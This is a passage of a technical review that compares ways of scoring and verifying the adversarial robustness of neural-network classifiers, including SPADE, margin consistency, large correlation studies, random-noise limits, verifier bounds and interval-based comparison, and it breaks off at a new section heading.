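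CLEVER and the simpler score that divides the margin by its gradient norm make the same kind of correction, so both would give the two networks different scores. ROBY and RDI don't make it. It would be hard to add to RDI afterwards, because RDI is a ratio of two feature distances and no longer contains a distance that could be converted into a distance in the input.

### Comparing neighbours before and after

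*SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) takes the inputs into account without using gradients. It builds one graph that links each sample to its $k$ nearest neighbours among the inputs, and another that does the same for the logits. If two samples are close in the input graph but far apart in the logit graph, a small change to the input may change the output a lot.

To measure distance in a graph, they treat every link as an electrical resistor of one ohm and compute the resistance between two samples. Checking every pair would take too long for a large dataset, so they compute an upper limit on the ratio of output distance to input distance:

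$$\text{SPADE} = \max_v \frac{\sum_{(p,q)\,\in\,\text{input graph}} (v_p-v_q)^2}{\sum_{(p,q)\,\in\,\text{output graph}} (v_p-v_q)^2}.$$

Here $v$ assigns a number to each sample, and the numbers are not all equal. The score is large if, for some $v$, the numbers differ a lot between samples linked in the input graph but only a little between samples linked in the output graph. Standard software can compute the score quickly as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the two graphs.

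Suppose the input graph links sample $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, while the output graph links $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$. The network has put $c$ between $a$ and $b$, which were neighbours, so the resistance between them rises from 1 to 2. No other pair's resistance grows by a larger factor, so the Lipschitz constant between the two graphs is 2. The SPADE score is about 2.62, which is a valid but slightly loose upper bound on that constant.

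This bound covers only the samples in the graphs, which don't include adversarial examples, and only distances measured along links. A link means that two samples are neighbours, whether they are 0.1 or 10 units apart, so nobody can convert the score into a perturbation budget. In the two-pixel example, both networks produce the same graphs and the same SPADE score, so SPADE doesn't correct for the stretching either.

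In experiments with ten neighbours per sample, the score correctly fell as adversarial training got stronger, from 42 to 33 across four MNIST networks and from 432 to 79 across five CIFAR-10 networks. This is a fairly easy test, because the networks for each dataset differed mainly in the strength of one defence. SPADE also misranked the MNIST networks when it used fewer than ten neighbours. Cheng and colleagues recommend a larger number, such as 20, but a defender with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know whether that is large enough.

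SPADE could not score two further CIFAR-10 networks, trained at the highest settings, because their output graphs split into disconnected pieces. This happens when all the nearest neighbours of a group's members belong to the same group. The score is then undefined, because assigning 0 to one piece and 1 to the rest makes the formula's denominator zero. Tight, widely separated clusters make such a split more likely, so the same property that gives a network a high RDI can make its SPADE score impossible to compute.

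SPADE can also select the most fragile-looking samples for closer study with another score. On ten random MNIST images, the average CLEVER score made an undefended network look about 490 times as robust as an adversarially trained one. On ten images selected by SPADE, CLEVER correctly ranked the adversarially trained network as more robust. The selection worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the selected images had higher CLEVER scores than random ones for two of three networks.

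### Ranking inputs by their logit margins

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, ask for less than a score for the whole model. They want to know which inputs a given network is most likely to get wrong under attack. They call a network *margin-consistent* if its logit margins put inputs in the same order as their minimum distortions. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $d(x)$ as the minimum distortion and $m(x)$ as the logit margin,

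$$d(x_1) \le d(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \le m(x_2).$$

They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every budget, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the fragile inputs from the safe ones. For example, the condition fails if two inputs have minimum distortions of 0.02 and 0.05 but logit margins of 3 and 1. With a budget of 0.03, only the first input is fragile, but any cut-off that flags it also flags the second.

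A small Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure that margins rank inputs correctly by their distance from the boundary. If the margin's constant is 1, an input at distance 1 from the boundary can have a margin of 0.9, while another at distance 5 has a margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the Lipschitz bound, but ranking by margin wrongly places the second input closer to the boundary.

To test real networks, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the minimum distortions with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order. All the networks had received some form of robust training:

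| Dataset and norm | Networks | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 19 | 0.68 to 0.82 for 17 networks; 0.28 and 0.43 for the others |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

This is good evidence for a score that needs only one forward pass per input. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of the fragile images at a budget of 8/255, the margin wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the safe images on most of the CIFAR networks. On the two networks with low τ, it wrongly flagged about 83%, which made it almost useless as a warning for them.

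Ding and colleagues (2020) and Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained those two networks with methods designed to enlarge the distance between inputs and the boundary. This may have made the stretching vary more from one input to another, but Ngnawé and colleagues don't establish the cause. The network with a τ of 0.43 still had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the group, so the failure doesn't mean that a network is weak.

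The features of these two networks still contained some of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the minimum distortion from the feature vector, using 5,000 training images whose minimum distortion they had estimated by attack. Its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

They suggest that margin consistency occurs when a network stretches distances towards the boundary by about the same factor near every input. The distances then stay in the same order, whatever the factor is. For instance, both networks in the two-pixel example are perfectly margin-consistent. But a margin of 1 means a distance of 1 in the first network and 0.1 in the second, so we can't tell which network is safer by comparing their margins.

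Real networks differ in this way too. At a budget of 8/255, the logit-margin cut-off that catches 95% of fragile images was 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 for another. An image with a margin of 5 would therefore count as safe on the first network but fragile on the second.

Complete neural collapse would also make it impossible to rank the images in a class by how close they are to the boundary, since they would all have the same feature vector and the same logit margin. The perfect clusters that give the highest possible RDI are therefore the worst case for this method. In practice collapse is never complete, and the remaining differences within each cluster make the ranking possible.

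A defender still needs some attacks to check that a network is margin-consistent and to choose the cut-off. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 of the 10,000 test images, set the cut-off from the results, and used the logit margins to estimate robust accuracy on the whole test set. The estimates differed from AutoAttack's figures by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points on average for the margin-consistent CIFAR networks, but by 14.7 and 11.1 points for the two exceptions. If FAB misses the nearest adversarial examples, the cut-off may be wrong.

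## Do the scores predict what attacks later find?

Most of the scores described so far were validated by their inventors, who attacked some networks and showed that the score ranked them in much the same order as the attacks did. This is an awkward way to validate a measure that is supposed to improve on attacks. If the rankings differ, the score may be wrong, or the attack may have missed a weakness that the score reflects. Even when the rankings match, both may be wrong. This may have happened with ROBY and RDI, whose inventors tested them against weak versions of PGD.

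### Settling a disagreement

If a score gives a safe distance of 0.5 and an attack finds an adversarial example at 0.3, the score is too high. But if the score gives 0.1 and the best attack needs 0.3, we can't tell from these two numbers alone which is closer to the minimum distortion. CLEVER's very low ℓ∞ scores on ImageNet had this problem.

Exact verification can resolve such cases for small networks. If a verifier proves that the minimum distortion is 0.29, the score was far too pessimistic. If it proves 0.12, the attack used a much larger distortion than it needed. But a score may behave differently on networks small enough to verify than on larger ones. CLEVER came closest to the attack distances on networks with only one hidden layer.

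For larger networks, researchers can record the scores and compare them with the results of stronger attacks developed later. The useful comparisons are between networks that the score and the original attack ranked differently. If a stronger attack agrees with the score on many of these pairs, the score probably detected a real difference in vulnerability. If it doesn't, the score may still be right, because the stronger attack may have missed the weakness too. The normalised score from Yu and colleagues passed a small test of this kind when it gave a poor rating to the distilled digit classifier, which had withstood PGD but not the Carlini-Wagner attack.

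### A correlation of 0.97 from a useless ranking

Even with a perfect attack, a correlation can make a score look much better than it is. Suppose a researcher tests a score on three undefended and three adversarially trained models, and a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model:

| Model | Adversarially trained? | Score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 | 6% |
| B | No | 2 | 4% |
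| C | No | 3 | 2% |
| D | Yes | 11 | 56% |
| E | Yes | 12 | 54% |
| F | Yes | 13 | 52% |

The Pearson correlation between score and robust accuracy is 0.97, but only because the score separates the two groups of models. Within each group, it ranks every pair of models in the wrong order. A buyer choosing among adversarially trained models would do better by picking at random than by using the score.

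Rank correlation only partly solves this problem. Of the 15 pairs, nine contain one model from each group, and the score orders all nine correctly and the other six incorrectly. Kendall's τ is therefore (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2. A score that separated defended from undefended models but ordered the models within each group at random would average 12 correct pairs out of 15, for a τ of 0.6. To show that a score can do more than detect a defence, researchers have to report the correlation within each group.

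### What 1,344 models showed

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind. They trained 1,344 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, training method, number of attack steps used in training, optimiser, batch size, and the use of image augmentation, extra data and early stopping. They then computed more than 20 measures on the training images and attacked every model with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

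Their main target was the *robust generalization gap*, which is how much lower a model's robust accuracy is on test images than on training images. This isn't the same as vulnerability. A model with a robust accuracy of 30% on both sets has no gap but is easy to fool, while one with 100% on training images and 60% on test images has a gap of 40 points and is much harder to fool. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues also compared the measures with robust accuracy on test images, which is closer to what a defender wants to know. The table shows Kendall's τ for seven of the measures across all the models:

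| Measure | Needs adversarial examples? | τ with gap | τ with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-norm | No | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Product of spectral norms | No | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Length of the input gradient | No | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Probability margin | No | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Inverse margin | No | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Yes | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Probability margin on PGD examples | Yes | 0.79 | 0.60 |

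The last measure agrees best with robust accuracy, but it comes close to using an attack's success on training images to predict the same attack's success on test images. None of the measures that avoid adversarial examples had a τ above 0.44 in absolute value, which corresponds to ranking about 72% of pairs correctly. The inverse margin reached 0.44, but unexpectedly, models with *smaller* margins on unaltered training images tended to be more robust. This makes sense if ordinary training produces large margins and steep slopes together, and is another reason not to use a margin without dividing it by a slope.

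Kim and colleagues single out input gradient length as a consistent predictor of the gap, even among models with similar losses under attack. Models with longer gradients had smaller gaps. A likely reason is that an overfitted model has almost no loss on its training images, so its loss gradient on those images is also short. Gradient length predicted robust accuracy poorly, though, with a τ of only −0.17. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found a close link between gradient length and vulnerability, but they used a single network design and a budget about a sixth as large.

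The study also contains a real case of the pooling problem. One measure estimates how far a network's weights can move before its accuracy on PGD examples changes drastically. Its τ with the gap was 0.59 across all the models but only 0.26 among the robust ones, which Kim and colleagues defined by a low average loss on PGD examples. They explain that the measure mostly separates robust models from non-robust ones, like the score in the six-model example.

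Pooling models can also hide a real relationship. *Boundary thickness*, an extension of the margin that uses adversarial examples, had a τ of −0.02 with the gap across all the models and −0.50 among the robust ones. An earlier study of models from only one kind of adversarial training had found a strong relationship, and Kim and colleagues found it again when they looked at that kind alone.

Predicting actual values was harder still. For the robust models, Kim and colleagues fitted linear formulas that combined the average loss on PGD examples with one other measure. The best formulas explained 91% of the variation in the gap but only 48% of that in robust test accuracy.

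They also tested more than 100 models from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The margin measures and gradient length still correlated with the gap. For path-norm, τ was only 0.09 across all the CIFAR-100 models but averaged 0.55 among models with the same architecture, so weight norms seem more useful when the architecture is fixed. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites the findings on margins and smoothness as a sign of how hard it is to find a reliable measure, but does not replicate those findings.

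The study is a limited test of attack-free scores because it leaves out CLEVER, the Fisher eigenvalue and the cluster scores. It also relies on ten-step PGD, which Kim and colleagues chose over AutoAttack partly because it takes less computation. Some models may therefore have ranked as robust because the attack was weak.

### Looking for the worst comparison

Averages can hide failures even when a study includes hundreds of models. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, developed a stricter test for measures that predict how much accuracy a network loses on new, unaltered data. They define an *environment* as two training setups that differ in one respect, such as four layers against five. They train each setup with ten random seeds, which gives 100 pairs of networks, and ask how often the measure predicts the wrong direction of change.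 In its simplest form, this *sign-error* is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \mathrm{sgn}(G'-G)\,\mathrm{sgn}(C'-C)\big],$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are the two networks' generalization errors and $C$ and $C'$ are the values of the measure. A pair adds 0 if the measure gets the direction right and 1 if it gets it wrong. The result for an environment is 0 for perfect prediction, 1 for consistent error and 0.5 for guessing.

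Dziugaite and colleagues judge a measure by its error in the worst environment instead of its average error. A score with an average sign-error of 0.1 over ten environments might be wrong a tenth of the time in each, which would be tolerable. But it might also be perfect in nine and always wrong in the one that changes the depth, so a defender who used it to compare a shallow network with a deep one would get the wrong answer every time.

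They ran this test on 24 measures, using two image datasets and about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure was wrong for all the pairs in at least one environment. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but many failed in most of the environments where depth changed. For width, the networks hardly differed, and only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after removing differences that could be random noise.

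To apply this test to susceptibility scores, researchers would replace $G$ with robust error or minimum distortion. They would need environments that each change only the depth, image size, training method or defence strength, and some in which training produces gradient masking. They would also have to drop pairs whose order depends on which strong attack they use. At the speeds RobustBench reported, attacking the twenty networks in each environment would take 32 to 302 hours, on top of the training. Most of the validations described earlier compare only a handful of networks.

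The sign-error test can't catch every fault, because it ignores pairs of classifiers whose robustness doesn't really differ. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's logits by ten, its robustness stays the same, so the test would drop the original and rescaled pair even if the score changed a thousandfold. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalization measures, proposes a complementary audit. Modest changes to a network's size, optimiser or stopping rule usually have little effect on how well it generalizes, so a measure that captures the underlying causes should also stay fairly steady. For susceptibility, an auditor could make changes that leave robustness nearly the same and check how much the score changes.

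### Measuring how long a model survives

Meyers (2025) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real adversaries. The conclusion comes from a survey of five years of attacks and defences, which compared the cost of each defence with its effect on altered and unaltered data. The survey also found that no known model meets international safety standards.

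As an alternative, Meyers and colleagues proposed the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, or TRASH. It borrows from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run. Here, a model survives until an attack makes it give a wrong answer. The heuristic compares the model's expected survival time under attack with the time needed to train it. If a model takes an hour to train and survives for a second, the attacker has the advantage, and the developer can reject the design early. When Meyers and colleagues varied the depth of ResNet models on several image datasets, they found that deeper models were not more robust. In a later study, they found that an attacker could spend pennies to compromise models that cost several dollars to train.

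This is a sensible way to think about costs, but it is still circular, because estimating the survival times requires running attacks. It also doesn't measure maximum potential susceptibility. An attacker with twice the hardware may halve the same model's survival time, and a slow network may survive longer only because each query takes longer. In one of the thesis's experiments, on support vector machines, well-chosen settings mattered more than extra computation. The time an attack took had a correlation of only 0.18 with the errors it caused, compared with 0.54 for its step size, which suggests that time is a weak guide to an attack's strength.

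### Predicting robustness before training

A developer who could predict robustness from the training data would not need to train and attack a model first. Dang, Le and Le (2024) tried this for text classifiers in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data and Adversarial Robustness*. They took many small samples from nine public text collections and described each sample with 13 features, including the number of classes, the number of different words, and how far apart the classes lie when another model converts the sentences into vectors. They then fine-tuned existing language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which means they continued the models' training on each sample, and ran four attacks on the resulting classifiers. Finally, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the average attack success rate from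 the 13 features.

The random forest's predictions were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points for BERT and 2.5 for RoBERTa on samples from collections it had already seen. The errors were about 4.5 points for both models on unseen collections. One prediction took 153 seconds, compared with 4,808 seconds for fine-tuning a model and attacking it.

These errors are small, but the test with unseen collections may be easier than it sounds. The nine collections include two versions of the Amazon reviews and two of the Yelp reviews, so an "unseen" collection could closely resemble one used for training. The random forest also had to learn from models that Dang and colleagues had already attacked, so its predictions would miss any weakness those attacks missed.

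The method also can't help someone choose between two models of the same type that different developers fine-tuned on the same data, because it gives both the same prediction even if one is much easier to fool. Dang and colleagues predicted lower attack success rates for adversarially trained models, but only because the features describe the training data, which included the altered texts.

The study's explanation of class separation is also hard to follow. One figure caption links more separated clusters to a more vulnerable model, while the main text links overlapping clusters to less robustness. So the study doesn't settle whether the separation that ROBY and RDI treat as a sign of robustness helps when it appears in the training data.

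Another approach is to score an architecture before training its weights. Researchers call such scores *zero-cost proxies* and use them to search automatically for good network designs without training every candidate. *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* (Kim, Ha and Hwang, 2023) proposes a proxy for finding robust designs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem about image size gives some reason to think this can work, because the gradient growth it predicts for untrained networks persisted after ordinary training. But a score computed before training can't account for how a developer will train the network. The 1,344 CIFAR-10 models used only three architectures, yet their robust test accuracy ranged from about zero to 65%. A proxy might help a developer pick a design, but a buyer can't use it to determine which of two finished ResNet18s is safer.

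### Why random noise finds so little

Many simple scores rely on random samples. The most obvious one would add noise to an input many times and count how often the answer changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that this count can be almost useless for high-dimensional inputs.

Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance $\epsilon$ from the input, so $\epsilon$ is the minimum distortion. Draw a random point from the ball of radius $\delta$ around the input, with $\delta$ at least as large as $\epsilon$. In $n$ dimensions, the probability that the point falls on the other side of the boundary is at most

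$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

In a plane, noise with a radius of twice the minimum distortion crosses the boundary about 20% of the time, so a few dozen samples would almost certainly reveal the weakness. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, even noise with a radius of five times the minimum distortion crosses with a probability below $3\times10^{-28}$. This is because only one direction leads straight to the boundary, and random noise spreads its length over all $n$ dimensions. A perturbation of length $\delta$ typically moves the input only about $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ toward the boundary, or less than 2% of its length for a CIFAR-10 image. A score that counts changed answers could therefore work in a test on two-dimensional data but fail completely on photographs.

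Real networks show the same pattern, though less strongly. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. In the median case, a gradient-based attack could fool the network on about 90% of test images. For each of these vulnerable images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball around it. When the ball's radius was five times the attack's distance, at least one perturbation changed the answer for only 2.6% of the images, rising to 40.6% at ten times the distance. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 samples at ten times the distance would almost never succeed, so real boundaries must bend, or other parts of them must lie nearby. But on ImageNet, noise at ten times the distance changed the answer for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19.

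Sutton and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a classifier can be accurate, stable under random noise, and vulnerable to a small adversarial change on almost all inputs. The effect depends on a gap between typical inputs and the decision boundary. In a model where that gap shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, random noise keeps changing the classifier's answer at a steady rate. A modest safety margin, though desirable in itself, therefore keeps random tests from detecting the remaining weakness.

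Much larger noise can still reach a flat boundary. If the noise in each coordinate has a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the minimum distortion, about 16% of samples cross the boundary in any number of dimensions. But for a CIFAR-10 image, the noise is then about 55 times as long as the minimum distortion. If that distortion is 0.2 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel typically shifts by a fifth of its range. At that distance, the results may depend more on how the network handles badly corrupted images than on the boundary near the original image.

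The theorem doesn't rule out every score that uses random samples. CLEVER measures gradients instead of counting changed answers, and if the margin falls at a constant rate, a single gradient gives the exact distance. But CLEVER can easily miss a change in the rate because of the same geometry. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a margin of 0.8 that falls in the most dangerous direction at a rate of 1 until a distance of 0.2, and at a rate of 10 after that. The minimum distortion is then 0.26. If CLEVER samples within a radius of 1, the probability that any of its 512,000 points reaches the steep region is less than 1 in $10^{21}$. It will measure a slope of 1 everywhere and give a safe distance of 0.8, about three times too large.

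## How can two classifiers be compared by their greatest possible susceptibility?

The most obvious definition of maximum potential susceptibility, the smallest minimum distortion over all possible inputs, can't help a defender choose between two classifiers, because it gives the worst possible score to every classifier that ever changes its answer. Suppose a classifier calls one image a cat and another a truck. If someone gradually fades the cat into the truck, the answer has to change somewhere along the way. The images just before and after the change are almost identical, so the minimum distortion there is practically zero.

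In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) get around this by letting the network decline to answer. It names a class only if its logit margin is larger than $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant. No input change within $\varepsilon$ can then switch the answer to another class. A network that always declined would also meet this guarantee, so Leino and colleagues measure the share of test images for which the network names the correct class. On MNIST, the share was 63% with $\varepsilon = 1.58$ in the ℓ2 norm.

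Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, keep every answer but exclude inputs on which the network is unsure. Their *minimal globally robust bound* for a class is the smallest margin δ such that no permitted change alters the answer on any input the network assigns to that class with a margin of at least δ. In one example, the adversary could black out a 3 × 3 square in the centre of an MNIST image. Within three hours, their verifier found the exact margin above which no input that the network classifies as a 2 can be turned into a 3. Methods that sampled images gave a value about a third as large, so a defender who relied on them would have treated some vulnerable inputs as safe.

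This bound is in logit units, so rescaling the logits changes it. To compare two networks, a defender can compute the share of real inputs whose margins fall below each network's bound. That share doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, and it is a ceiling on the share of inputs whose classification an adversary could flip. The ceiling may be pessimistic, because the bound has to hold for meaningless noise as well as for real images.

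### Three usable definitions

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) concludes that researchers still need to agree on a precise definition of global robustness. For comparing models, three definitions work reasonably well. All of them use a sample of real inputs, like those the classifier will meet in use. If $m(x)$ is the margin at an input, $L$ the margin's Lipschitz constant and $d(x)$ the minimum distortion, they are

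$$S_{\text{slope}}=\frac{L}{\text{median of } m(x)},\qquad S_{\text{share}}(\varepsilon)=\Pr[d(x)\le\varepsilon],\qquad r_q=\text{the } q\text{-quantile of } d(x).$$

$S_{\text{slope}}$ is $L$, the largest output change per unit of input, divided by a typical margin so that rescaling the logits doesn't change the score. If $L$ is 10 and the median margin is 5, the score is 2, and at least half of the inputs are provably safe from any change smaller than 1/2. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) computes a Lipschitz bound for every pair of classes and treats these bounds as a global measure of robustness. Because the bounds are not divided by a margin, they are comparable only between networks whose logits have similar scales.

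Some verifiers instead bound how far the output can move between any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The usual approach, described in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), is to analyse two copies of the network together. If no logit can move by more than 0.5, the margin can't fall by more than 1, so every input with a margin above 1 is safe. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022), such bounds were about 13% to 40% above the exact values on small networks. On larger ones, the exact methods couldn't finish in a reasonable time.

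$S_{\text{share}}$ is the adversarial frequency defined earlier, the share of inputs that an adversary could flip within the budget. The quantile $r_q$ uses the same distances but fixes the share instead of the budget. Suppose ten images have minimum distortions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can flip 30% of them. With $q$ set to 10%, the safe radius $r_q$ is 0.2. On a large sample, a low quantile such as 5% is better than the minimum, which depends on a single possibly mislabelled image.

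All three definitions can hide a weak class. *GF-Score* (2026) splits an attack-free score by class and finds two ImageNet models that have a positive overall score even though at least one class has no certified robustness. On CIFAR-10, "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of 17 models. A defender who cares about one class should compute its score separately.

### A lower ceiling may only reflect a better proof

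For large networks, a defender usually can't compute these quantities exactly, but can get an upper bound from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to an image will make the network misclassify it. Any image the verifier fails to certify might be vulnerable, so the share of uncertified images is the largest share that an adversary could make the network get wrong.

This ceiling depends on the verifier as well as the network. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) ran two verifiers on the same MNIST network. A fast verifier certified 14% of the images and a slower one 22%. Running the slower one only on the images that the fast one had failed to certify brought the total to 36%. The ceiling was therefore 86% with the fast verifier, 78% with the slower one and 64% with both. Maleki and colleagues put the upper limit on the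 network's robust accuracy at 48%, so the true share of vulnerable images was between 52% and 64%.

A network can be robust by design and still get a poor upper bound on its susceptibility. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds such networks from pairs of neurons whose inputs always have the same sum. Suppose one neuron receives $1+t$, the other receives $1-t$, and the adversary can set $t$ anywhere from −3 to 3. The larger input is always at least 1. But either input can be as low as −2, so a verifier that treats the neurons separately has to allow for both inputs being negative at once. It therefore fails to certify the network, even though no permitted change can alter the network's classification.

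Comparing the upper bound on susceptibility of a network trained for certification with that of an ordinary network will probably exaggerate the difference in robustness. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), networks trained for certification are more robust than ordinary ones but also easier to verify, so even an imprecise verifier can certify many of their inputs.

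*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that retraining a model with different random seeds changes its certified robustness by more than many published improvements. A defender comparing two finished models can ignore how other seeds would have performed. But the networks that did best on one test set didn't reliably do best on another. The correlation was strong on MNIST but weak on images of frost on Mars, so a close result is worth checking on new inputs.

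### Comparing intervals

Attacks provide the missing floor. If an attack flips 12% of the inputs, the true share is at least 12%, and if a verifier certifies 70%, it is at most 30%. Suppose that a defender has these results for three models, on the same inputs and with the same budget:

| Model | Flipped by attacks | Proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 30% |
| B | 35% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

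A is safer than B on these inputs because an adversary could flip at most 30% of A's answers, while attacks have already flipped 35% of B's. A also looks safer than C because its lower and upper bounds are both below C's, but the comparison is undecided because their ranges overlap. The true shares could be 15% for A and 40% for C, or 28% for A and 22% for C.

Showing that A is safer than C requires lowering A's ceiling or raising C's floor. A tighter proof that brought A's ceiling below 20% would be enough, as would a stronger attack that flipped more than 30% of C's answers. Attacking A harder could only raise A's floor, and a tighter proof for C could only lower C's ceiling, so neither would help a defender with a limited budget show that A is safer.

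The two kinds of result can also be checked against each other. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) shows that accuracy under AutoAttack stays above certified accuracy at every budget tested. If it fell below, the proof, the code or the experimental setup would have to contain a mistake.

Complete verification, which runs until it proves an input safe or finds an adversarial example, shrinks each interval to a single number. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it a faithful way to compare two networks. But the method is too slow for most large networks, so a defender must usually use intervals for those.

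The intervals apply only to the tested inputs, and sampling adds uncertainty. With 1,000 random inputs, shares of 30% and 35% each have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the five-point gap is probably real. With 100 inputs, each standard error is nearly five points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

If nobody runs attacks, the lower bound on each model's susceptibility is zero. The possible ranges are then 0–30% for A, 0–60% for B and 0–50% for C, so the defender can't show that any model is safer than another. The defender can still rank the guarantees, with A's the best, then C's, then B's. If the requirement is that an adversary must not be able to flip more than 40% of the answers, the defender can accept A, but can't conclude that B and C fail. Scores such as CLEVER don't support even these conclusions, because they estimate distances rather than guarantee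 them.

If the defender counts wrong answers rather than changed ones, a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is a lower bound on its worst error rate under attack, and measuring it requires no attacks. A model proved to get at most 30% of answers wrong under attack is therefore safer than one that gets 32% wrong without any attack.

### What makes a comparison fair

The two models should have the same task and threat model, as with the relative attack-surface measures for software. The defender should also test them on the same inputs and report their ordinary accuracy next to the score, because even a useless classifier can score well. One that labels every input "cat" has zero susceptibility by all the definitions above, since no attacker can change its output.

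The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Bunzel found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ threat model were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture. Part of the 12.0-point gap therefore came from comparing different architectures.

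Distances for two classifiers are comparable only if they are in the same units, and a mismatch is easy to miss. A budget of 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 1. If one model's code divides the pixels by 0.25 before they enter the network, distances measured after that step are four times as large. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studies classifiers that first describe a bird by 312 attributes, each scored from 0 to 1. He reports that a defence raised the smallest successful change to these scores from 0.46 to over 4,200. But no two points in that space are more than $\sqrt{312}\approx 17.7$ apart, so if any point were really 4,200 away from a change of answer, the classifier would have to give the same answer everywhere in the space. The formula adds a small constant to the margin before dividing by the length of the weights,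 so very small weights could have inflated the result.

Two percentages are comparable only if they have the same denominator. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy, as a share of all inputs, with robustness under attack, as a share of the inputs that the detector classifies correctly without an attack. The two differ by up to 30 points. Suppose a detector classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly, a verifier certifies 60 of those, and an attack flips 12 of the 80. The paper's method would give a certified accuracy of 60% and a robustness of 85% (68 of 80), a gap of 25 points. As a share of all inputs, robustness is 68%, and the gap is 8 points.

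The test inputs should be unaltered and have known labels. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that treating a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example assumes that nobody has already attacked the input. If an adversary has altered an image of a cat so that the classifier labels it "truck", the altered image may get a large safe radius for the wrong label.

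Finally, the attacks that set the floors shouldn't favour either model. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* found that training a digit classifier on adversarial examples from one attack made it look more robust when tested with that attack, but not when tested with the paper's own stronger method. A model trained against PGD should therefore also be tested with attacks it wasn't trained on.

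Even a fair comparison may leave the defender with one model that is more accurate and another that is more robust. The Software Engineering Institute gives a rule for this case. If $q$ is the probability that an adversary manipulates an input, the more robust model is worth choosing when

$$\text{benefit} > \frac{1-q}{q}\times\text{cost},$$

where the benefit is its advantage on manipulated inputs and the cost is its disadvantage on ordinary ones.

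The rule also works with intervals. Suppose an ordinary model is 94% accurate on unmanipulated inputs and between 0% and 10% accurate under the worst manipulation, while a hardened model is 86% accurate and between 40% and 60% accurate, respectively. Hardening loses 8 points on unmanipulated inputs and gains between 30 and 60 on manipulated ones. The hardened model is the better choice if an adversary manipulates more than about 21% of inputs, and the ordinary model is better below about 12%. Between those thresholds, the choice depends on where the true accuracies fall within the intervals.

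### Curves that cross

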